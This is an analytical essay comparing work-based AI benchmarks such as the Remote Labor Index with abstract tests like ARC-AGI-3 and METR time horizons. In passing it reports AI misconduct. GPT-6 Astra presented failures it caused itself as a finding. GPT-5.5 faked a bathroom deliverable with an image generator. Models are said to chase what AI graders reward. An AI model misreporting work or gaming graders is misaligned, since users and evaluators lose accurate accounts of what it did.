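The 2.5 per cent comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) advertised on Upwork for freelancers willing to sell samples of past client work, and paid an average of $41 per sample. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, discarded most of the projects, and added some from elsewhere to make a final set of 240. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the finished work. The median time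 a professional took was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Upwork divides its work into 64 categories, of which 23 appear in the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, anything that requires talking to the client, and work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects lean towards things people can see or hear, such as 3D models, buildings, videos and music.

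Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and give it one of three grades. The lowest grade means that a reasonable client would reject the work. The middle grade means that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work does. The highest grade means that it is also better overall than the freelancer's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the middle or highest grade. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

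In one example, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (rectangular with trimmed corners) and wants the same ring with a marquise stone (a narrow oval with two pointed ends). The freelancer must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The only input file is an image with a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

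In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described how three AI models did on this job. The strongest, Claude Fable 5, worked inside Claude Code on a Linux desktop with more than thirty professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D design. It had up to 24 hours and $150 of computing. After each version, a second agent opened the files and criticised them as a demanding client would, and Fable revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

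Fable's ring was much better than any earlier model's, but the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone in place, were crude and rounded. The Center judged that no client would accept the ring as finished work, so the project added nothing to Fable's automation rate. This strictness makes the rate easy to interpret, since a client can't use an incomplete ring design. But it also leaves out a lot of progress, which is why the RLI has an Elo rating as well.

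### From six projects to ninety-nine

These are the best results at four dates, with the setup the agents had:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30; one hour; little specialist software |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent product |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150; 24 hours; critic; 30 programs |
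| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Up to 24 hours; budget not reported |

Multiplying a model's published percentage by 240 gives its number of successful projects. Mazeika and colleagues planned to score only 230 projects and leave out the ten public ones, but the published rates are multiples of 1/240, so the public ones seem to count too. Even if a model had seen all ten in training, they could add only about four percentage points to its score.

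July's result appeared as both 16.1 and 15.8 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the American government restricted access to the model. The higher figure is 35 successes out of 218. The lower one probably comes from evaluators later accepting three of the remaining 22 projects, which would bring the total to 38 out of 240.

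The November figure is less certain because it comes from an article on a Dutch news site, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which cites the RLI leaderboard of 10 November. An earlier edition of the official leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, confirms the July score, with Fable 5 in first place at 15.80 per cent, but it predates Fable 5.2. The Dutch article lists the next four places as Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 per cent, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8, Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") at 17.1. All of these correspond to whole numbers of projects, so they at least look like genuine RLI results.

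### How much of the gain came from the model

Between February and July, the best score rose 3.8-fold, but almost everything about the test setup also changed. In the July results, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent in the new setup, twice what Opus 4.6 had scored in the old one. That doubling could have come from a better model, better software, the critic or more time and money. Fable 5 scored 1.9 times as much as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of harness and critic, so most of that gain presumably came from the model.

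Even this comparison is imperfect, because Opus had a budget of $50 per project and Fable had $150. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable costs more per token, and it set both limits so that most projects would finish within them. Tripling the budget therefore bought much less than three times as much work.

The Center found that the critic improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it doesn't say by how much. It also didn't run Fable 5 in the old setup, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on the new one. An earlier change gives weak evidence about how much the setup matters. The first agents had only an hour for jobs that took people days, and Brand and Burnham worried that this lowered the agents' scores. By the time the researchers tested Opus 4.5, they had extended the time limit considerably and installed more software, yet the model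 still scored only 3.75 per cent. So the lack of time and programs can't have been the main obstacle for the models of late 2025. A more capable model might still benefit much more from the same programs, as a trained architect gets more out of drawing software than a beginner does.

The most surprising jump is from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model, which went from 43 projects to 99. If the Center ran both in the same way, the newer model must account for nearly all of the increase. But without a description of the two runs, we can't rule out that the agent also had a better critic or a larger budget. Anthropic might also have trained Fable 5.2 on many assignments of this type. The model would still be just as useful to somebody who wants a ring design, but the gain would be weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar work.

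The budget also affects whether anyone would want to use the agent. If Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At an acceptance rate of 41.3 per cent, the cost would fall to about $363. These figures are upper limits because many runs cost less than $150, but they leave out the client's time. The RLI's measure of savings counts a failed project at the freelancer's usual price, leaving out the money spent on the failed attempt and the work of discovering that it failed.

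### Does the score double every three months?

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety announced the November result on X with the claim that the score doubles every three months. From October 2025 to 10 November 2026 is about twelve and a half months:

number of doublings = log₂(41.3 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 4.05

doubling time ≈ 12.5 months ÷ 4.05 ≈ 3.1 months

The claim fairly describes the past year as a whole but is less accurate for shorter periods within it. The doubling time was about 4.7 months between October and February, 2.6 months from February to July, and 2.9 months from July to November. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in November would have been 21.3 per cent and the doubling time for the whole period about 4 months.

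The starting point is also uncertain, because it rests on only six successes in 240. If the RLI's projects were a random sample of similar freelance jobs, the first agents' success rate on all such jobs could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent. Starting points in that range give doubling times from about 2.3 to 4.1 months. The researchers also improved the harness along the way, so this is the growth rate of the best available setup's performance, not of the models' alone.

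The claim cannot hold for long as a forecast, because one more doubling would bring the score to about 83 per cent in February 2027 and another would take it past 100 in May. It is more sensible to extend the trend in the odds of success, which can keep doubling without the percentage ever reaching 100. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70 over the period, doubling every 2.6 months. If that rate continued, the score would be about 61 per cent in February and 78 per cent in May.

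Even that assumes the remaining projects are only somewhat harder than the ones AI can already do. The Center for AI Safety's July examples of work AI still couldn't do included transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, both of which a professional can do quickly. If a fifth of the projects depend on abilities like these, and those abilities improve slowly, the score will level off near 80 per cent. It will rise past that if the same improvements in computer use enable AI to do all of these projects.

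### The same model at 71 and 2.5 per cent

GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting on GDPval but at a medium one on the RLI, where it scored 2.5 per cent. Neither the setting nor the length of the projects is likely to explain a 28-fold difference in scores. RLI projects take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the human time rose.

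The amount of context can't explain much either, because both tests supply all the necessary information in the prompt and files. The type of output is a better explanation. GDPval asks mostly for text and office files, which language models have trained on heavily. An RLI project may require a furnished apartment in 3D or an animated advertisement synchronised to a voice recording, and models are generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text. According to Scale AI, the few projects the first agents completed were mostly sound effects, logos and advertisements, reports, and data retrieval. The reports and data retrieval would fit easily into GDPval.

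The software made this worse. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents had to use free substitutes. In the other early setup, agents made videos with a separate model, Google's Veo 3, which often garbled on-screen text. An agent could plan a good advertisement and still fail because Veo misspelled a caption.

Differences in grading may account for some of the gap. GDPval's experts do not know which answer came from a machine. The RLI's evaluators know which work is the professional's reference, so any prejudice against AI could lower its grade. GDPval also counts a tie as a success for the AI even if both answers are mediocre, while the RLI requires work that a client would accept. But in both tests people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a stricter standard alone seems very unlikely to explain the difference between 71 per cent and 2.5 per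 cent.

Scale AI's breakdown of the early failures also suggests that the work itself was at fault, since many of the projects had flaws that no grader, blind or not, would have accepted. In 45.6 per cent of failed projects the quality was poor, often childlike. In 35.7 per cent something was missing, such as most of a video. Files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6 per cent, and in 14.8 per cent the parts were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape from one picture to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

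GPT-5.2 was good at producing documents and very poor at producing designs, and the two scores measured these different parts of its ability. Anyone who had seen only the GDPval score would have overestimated the model's breadth, while the RLI score alone would have led them to underestimate its usefulness in an office.

### Why an AI judge passed so much bad work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opened both sets of files in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent. The Center then ran the judge on two models it had not used to set the threshold. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for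 human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent.

If the judge accepted everything that people accepted, its pass rate depends on f, the share of failed projects that it wrongly passed:

judge's pass rate = true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The share of bad projects that the judge passed, f, is about 12.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and about 11.4 per cent for Opus 4.8. Both figures must be higher if the judge also rejected some good work. For the earlier models, f could hardly have been more than about 3 per cent, because the judge passed only about 3 per cent of their projects in total. So the judge passed bad work roughly four times as often when the models improved.

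The likely reason is that newer models fail in ways that are harder to spot. The Center had set the threshold using models that often returned truncated videos or crude drawings, which are easy to reject. In one later project, a client wanted a floor plan and a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. The Center points out that current agents are worst at operating professional software in this way, so the judge has the same weakness as the model it is judging.

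The judge's leniency inflates low scores proportionally much more than high ones, because there are more failed projects to pass by mistake. Dividing all future scores by two or three to correct them would therefore be a mistake. With f at 12 per cent, a model with a true rate of 41.3 per cent would get about 48 per cent from the judge, an overestimate of only a sixth. The judge also ranked the models nearly in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help to compare models even when it can't measure how good each one is.

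Automated judging is easier to defend for APEX-Agents, where the judge checks specific facts, such as the present value of a payment to shareholders. On GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Developers add a further risk if they reward models in training for pleasing AI judges. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but an AI judge would be especially unlikely to detect this kind of failure.

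Human judges need checking too. The RLI's evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but few projects were passing, and two people who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3 per cent, random agreement would fall to about 52 per cent, so measuring agreement again now would be much more informative. Brand and Burnham also note that neither GDPval nor the RLI does much to show that evaluators judge as a paying customer would rather than by appearances.

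### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI knows exactly what standard its customers apply, because they are its own researchers. Early in 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tested AI agents on his own regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI described his approach as choosing tasks that people do routinely and returning to them as models improve. It has since expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover tasks such as graphic design, data analysis and planning a research project. The models must gather context and use tools, and staff judge the output against a rubric, a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet.

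In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of rubric items on average. Yet all of the two models' outputs would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted them. To see how both can be true, suppose each task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten on only about 1 per cent of tasks. To pass half of the tasks, it would need to meet each requirement about 93 per cent of the time.

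Real requirements are not independent, and some matter far more than others. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the experiment could have been sound, and the report could have met several requirements, but the main conclusion was wrong. Some tests therefore give no partial credit for serious errors. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that IBTimes UK describes, an invented citation reduces a submission's main score to zero.

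Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart with far too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. Nobody had written down how much to leave out, but a person could have inferred it from the examples.

According to Epoch AI's list of publications, a second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), came out on 17 November. Hong tested these two models and four others, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees. A week earlier, Fable 5.2 had reportedly completed 41.3 per cent of RLI projects as well as the freelancers had. The two results are compatible, because Epoch's work involves more judgment and depends on knowing how Epoch does things. But the difference between them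 is a reason not to treat either one as a measure of Fable 5.2's general capability.

The Epoch Automation Reports also drop tasks that models have mastered. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average then covers only work that AI has not yet mastered. If Epoch removed every task as soon as a model could do it, the score could stay at 65 per cent while AI took over most of the institute's work. Tracking automation at Epoch therefore requires knowing which tasks were removed as well as the results on those that remain.

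### Reading everything the agent did

Hong and colleagues learned more from Astra's bad experiment than from its score. Open-world evaluations rely even more on studying what the agent did. Researchers give an agent one long, messy real-world job, such as setting up a small organisation or running a shop, and people then read the full log of its actions. Anthropic's Project Vend resembled this, as did Mollick's business trial until he stopped it.

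Reading the logs helps to separate causes that a score combines. Suppose an agent fails to register a local sports club and open a bank account for it. The failure is weak evidence about the model if the bank's website blocked automated visitors, but strong evidence if the agent filled in the wrong legal form and never checked. The logs also show how much help an agent had when it succeeded. A person who clicked "I am not a robot" gave it trivial help, but a person who told it to try a different type of legal entity may have solved the hardest part. Readers may also catch an agent that has faked its result, as GPT-5.5 did with the bathroom.

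Open-world evaluations also include parts of work that other tests remove, such as websites that change during the job, people who reply late or misunderstand, and early mistakes that cause trouble two weeks later. The tasks don't need an answer key, so researchers can choose jobs for which nobody could write one in advance. That makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test.

The main weakness is the small number of tasks. One success in one attempt shows that an agent can do the job, but at the usual 5 per cent threshold it is consistent with a success rate as low as one in twenty. Three successes in three attempts would rule out only rates below about 37 per cent, so the agent could still fail more than half the time. Repeating the evaluation is expensive, and conditions may have changed by the second attempt. Readers can also disagree about which mistake in a log of several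 thousand actions mattered most. An open-world evaluation is a good way to find out why an agent fails, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

### What a perfect score would leave undone

Brand and Burnham expect higher scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI to mean more useful AI, but they argue that models could saturate all three and still be unable to do whole jobs. In each test, the model receives one fixed prompt, works alone and hands in one set of files. At work, people find out what is wanted through conversation, and they revise drafts after showing them to others. They also have to respect a company's policies and plans, which the tests leave out. Confidential details were also removed from the files supplied with the tasks, which may have made them simpler than real ones.

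AI agents now write much of the code at some companies, but programmers still decide what to build, divide up the work and check the results. Brand and Burnham expect the same change in other professions if models master these tests, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and verifying. They think a model with a perfect score would be an excellent assistant for isolated tasks.

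The tests also cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations include a task that at least five benchmark prompts cover, and those prompts cover 924 of 18,797 tasks. Mercor sells this kind of test and would like to see more of them. Many of the uncovered jobs are physical, but healthcare and education also involve plenty of desk work, and only 12 of 89 groups of healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 groups in education meet the five-prompt standard.

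The argument is weaker for freelancers than for employees. A company that orders a logo on Upwork usually doesn't want the designer to understand its long-term strategy, and the job ends once the company has an acceptable logo. For some freelancers, a high score on the RLI would come close to showing that AI can do their work. Siddiq and Zhang found a small fall in demand on Upwork, but their data ended in March 2026, when the best agent completed about 4 per cent of RLI projects.

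Even so, the brief that an RLI agent receives differs somewhat from what the freelancer started with, because freelancers supplied the briefs and files after finishing the jobs, and reviewers asked them for anything that was missing. If the client with the ring had first asked for "something more elegant" and taken three messages to settle on a marquise stone, the agent would have started with the stone already chosen.

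## How work-based evidence compares with abstract tests and capability indices

GPT-6 Astra completed about a fifth of the RLI's freelance projects. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test that prompted much of September's talk of AGI, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. There is a reasonable case for taking the puzzle score more seriously, because a freelance project tests many practised skills at once, such as 3D modelling and video editing, while ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test transfer directly.

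### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private games for official evaluations, and 55 are for a competition.

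The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and thinking does not count as an action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI 100, for which the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1 per cent. Astra's 62.7 per cent is therefore not the share of games it won. An agent could score about 63 per cent by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels worth 63 per cent of the marks and never finishing the rest.

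The human results also need care, because people can solve 100 per cent of the games only in the sense that somebody solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. The human baseline has also become easier to match. At the launch in March 2026 it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it is now the median player among those who completed the level. If the second-best player needed 14 actions and the median player 20, an AI that took 20 would have scored 49 per cent under the old rule and would score 100 per cent now.

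A change like that cannot explain much of the progress since March, when the best model scored 0.37 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test the model at only one reasoning setting.

### Which of Astra's scores bears on transfer

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

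OpenAI had already found something similar with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

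The 99.9 per cent is the more relevant figure for judging transfer, because nobody built these memory settings for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, so a customer's system would have them too. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every user of a developer's interface can switch on, but rejects any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark. A test with Duke University illustrates his objection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game.

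Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness is still the right figure for comparing developers, because that harness gives every model the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on it. Many reports compare that score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, with only its own notes.

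In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI. In the standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in an improvised, algebra-like notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

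But only the individual games were new. Their format had been public for six months, and a developer could have written thousands of similar games for its model to practise on. Chollet's definition divides by experience, so it matters a great deal whether OpenAI did this. Without that information, the 99.9 per cent result is strong evidence of transfer to new games of a known type, but much weaker evidence of transfer to customs forms. ARC Prize says the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

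The 99.9 per cent run was also expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

The test can no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, all tested in November. The page does not list the harness used for each score, and the column appears to mix results from the two harnesses, so these figures may not be comparable with the low scores further down.

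### Ten abilities and one total

ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of ability in depth. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrowed a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' main account of how human abilities fit together, and adapted the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. There are ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent:

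- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57, though both models are now old. GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks for mathematics, nearly full marks for knowledge and zero for storing long-term memories.

An average score can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90 per cent, the same as a system with nine points out of ten for everything, but it would not remember its employer's instructions from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point, comparing such a system to a person with amnesia. If the ability scores were multiplied, as tasks are in Kremer's theory of production, the two systems would score 0 and 35 per cent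 (0.9¹⁰). Neither rule is right for all work, since many jobs make little use of hearing, for example, but the first system's drop from 90 per cent to 0 is a good reason to read the ten scores and ignore the total.

They also warn that developers can use strength in one ability to mask weakness in another. For example, a model can appear to remember a long history by holding it in a very large working memory. Brockman would say that this is good enough if the system adapts. In real work, this substitute fails when the history becomes too long or when nobody has written down what matters, which is Patel's complaint about notes.

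### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, whose Anthropic version METR used to estimate how much AI research had sped up, combines roughly forty benchmarks into one number. Few models have taken all of them, and a plain average would reward a model for skipping the hard ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

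expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. The benchmarks can be compared because some models have taken more than one. If two models took both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second test is, so a third model that took only the hard one can be placed on the same scale.

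The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

The index handles missing scores well, but it assumes that one number can describe each model. If two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model that scores 73 per cent on both has a capability of 160. A model that scores 96 per cent on one and 50 per cent on the other gets the same 160 from a least-squares fit, although it would be much riskier to deploy. Epoch also has to use the benchmarks that exist. If most of them test mathematics and programming, a developer whose models improve at both will climb the index quickly, even if those models are no better at planning an event.

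### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon looks easier to interpret, because its unit is hours of human work. METR collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people doing them. It runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve of almost the same form as Epoch's:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person takes, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50 per cent horizon), and the slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, every doubling of length cuts the odds of success by 45 per cent, and the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about a fifth of h. A model with a ten-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about two hours. How capable a model sounds depends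 heavily on the reliability required. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the best 50 per cent horizons were then several hours.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks near that length, some that the model passes and some that it fails. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 the next month, it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and later corrected the estimate to about 12. By May it considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the best model it had measured, Claude Mythos Preview, was at 16 hours or more. A stronger model would pass nearly all the tasks, leaving almost no failures to fit the curve to. METR could fix this with longer tasks, but somebody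 has to write each one and pay a professional to spend days or weeks on it.

The suite's measurements can also be wrong below its ceiling. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, that led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Does one general factor run through the scores?

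Epoch's index would make more sense if AI models that do well on one test tended to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. Psychologists summarise this pattern in people with a general factor, *g*. Several researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI models using factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying quantities could account for the correlations among many test scores.

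Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They concluded that the models' ability was not a single thing. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reached a different conclusion in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), which covered 591 models and 12 tests. They found that models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, and they identified a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, as when a student has revised every subject.

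The two results conflict less than they seem to, since a single general factor can usually account for the correlations among three factors. Both studies also used models that are very weak by current standards. Greg Burnham of Epoch did a similar analysis on newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). One component again accounted for much of the variation. The second component mostly distinguished Anthropic's models, which were better at working as agents and worse at vision and mathematics than their general level would suggest.

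There is probably something like a general factor in AI test scores, but this does not show that any of the models is general. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent in mathematics, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent at running a shop. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find a single factor, yet the best model would still fail at the shop 96 times in 100. Correlation depends only on how the models differ, so a weakness they all share does not lower it.

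A common factor can also appear without any transfer between skills. Suppose a developer sells ten separate programs, one for each of ten jobs, and doubles the training budget of all ten every year. If we treat each year's set as one system, its ten scores will rise together and produce an almost perfect general factor, even though no program could do another's job. Real developers train a single model, and some skills surely help with others, but we cannot learn how much from the correlations alone. Correlated scores are better evidence of transfer in people, because most people have not practised for the tests, and nobody has increased their training in every subject at the same time.

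Correlations between tests also depend on the range of models sampled. Scores on almost any set of tests will correlate highly if the sample includes both tiny and very large models, just as height and reading ability correlate in a school with pupils aged five to eighteen. A firm choosing a supplier compares only the top models, where differences in training can easily outweigh a small difference in general capability.

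### Where the rankings agree and the levels clash

The table compares four of the models that have scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and the RLI:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 41.3% |

Both tests put the model from early 2026 far behind the three from the autumn, and so would Epoch's index. Almost any test can show whether this year's models are better than last year's, but these two rank the leading models differently. Argon and Fable 5.2 are a quarter of a point apart on the games, yet Fable completed more than twice as many freelance projects. Astra leads on the games but completed half as many projects as Fable.

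Abstract tests and work-based tests disagree even more on the level of models' scores than on their ranking. The three leading models scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, but the best of them failed most of the RLI, and Fable 5.2 did not meet the standard for Epoch's own staff. Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, completing a few freelance jobs but scoring almost nothing on the games. It would therefore be wrong to treat abstract tests as simply easier than work, or as an early stage on the way to it. A lack of memory between moves can make a model fail a game but hardly affect its work on a logo, which depends instead on skill with design software that the game doesn't require.

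Tests built from work also give conflicting results. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI's results put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, IBTimes UK reports. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were therefore only 0.3 points apart, yet one did twice as well as the other on the RLI. OpenAI chose what to publish, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, but that would not explain so large a discrepancy. The more likely reason is that the two tests contain different work. A GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra might help explain the pattern, but OpenAI had not reported one by late October, according to EconoTimes.

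### Freelance projects that did not get harder with length

The sharpest conflict is between the RLI and time horizons. The professionals who did the RLI's projects recorded how long each one took, so the Center for AI Safety could check whether AI did worse on longer projects, as the time-horizon model predicts. When it grouped the projects by human time, each model's success rate, as judged by human evaluators, stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that the time-horizon model fits this work poorly, and it still reports the automation rate as its main measure.

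Few projects had succeeded by July (Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of 240), so a gentle decline in success with project length could have escaped notice, but a decline as steep as the one in the METR example above, with β at 0.6, would have been visible. The professionals' times follow a log-normal distribution, with a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. With a decline that steep, Fable should have completed about 35 per cent of the shortest quarter of projects and 3 per cent of the longest quarter, or 21 projects against 2.

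Comparing levels gives the same result. METR's corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, just above the length of the RLI's median project. Project lengths in the RLI are spread symmetrically around the median on a log scale, so a model with that horizon should complete about half of the projects, whatever the slope of its success curve. Opus completed 10 of 240, although the curve predicts well over a third even at 6 hours, the bottom of METR's interval.

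An AI's chance of success should fall as a job takes more steps, because each step is another chance to go wrong. But the hours a job takes a person are a poor measure of how many steps it takes an AI. An illustrator may spend a week colouring frames that a program can fill in with one command, while a trained listener can transcribe two minutes of music very quickly, yet the AI fails at the start. The Center gives digital art and coding as examples of work that takes a person hours and current models only minutes.

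Longer projects may still be harder for AI within one kind of work. Suppose an AI completes 60 per cent of short data reports and 40 per cent of long ones, but 10 per cent of short music jobs and none of the long ones. If music makes up 60 per cent of the short projects and 25 per cent of the long ones, and data reports make up the rest, the AI's overall success rate is 30 per cent at both lengths. A success rate that stays flat across project lengths in the whole RLI is therefore compatible with METR's finding that longer software tasks are harder for AI. It contradicts only the idea that the same curve describes remote work in general. METR had found signs that the curve differs between kinds of work in 2025, when horizons for operating software by sight were tens of times shorter than those for programming.

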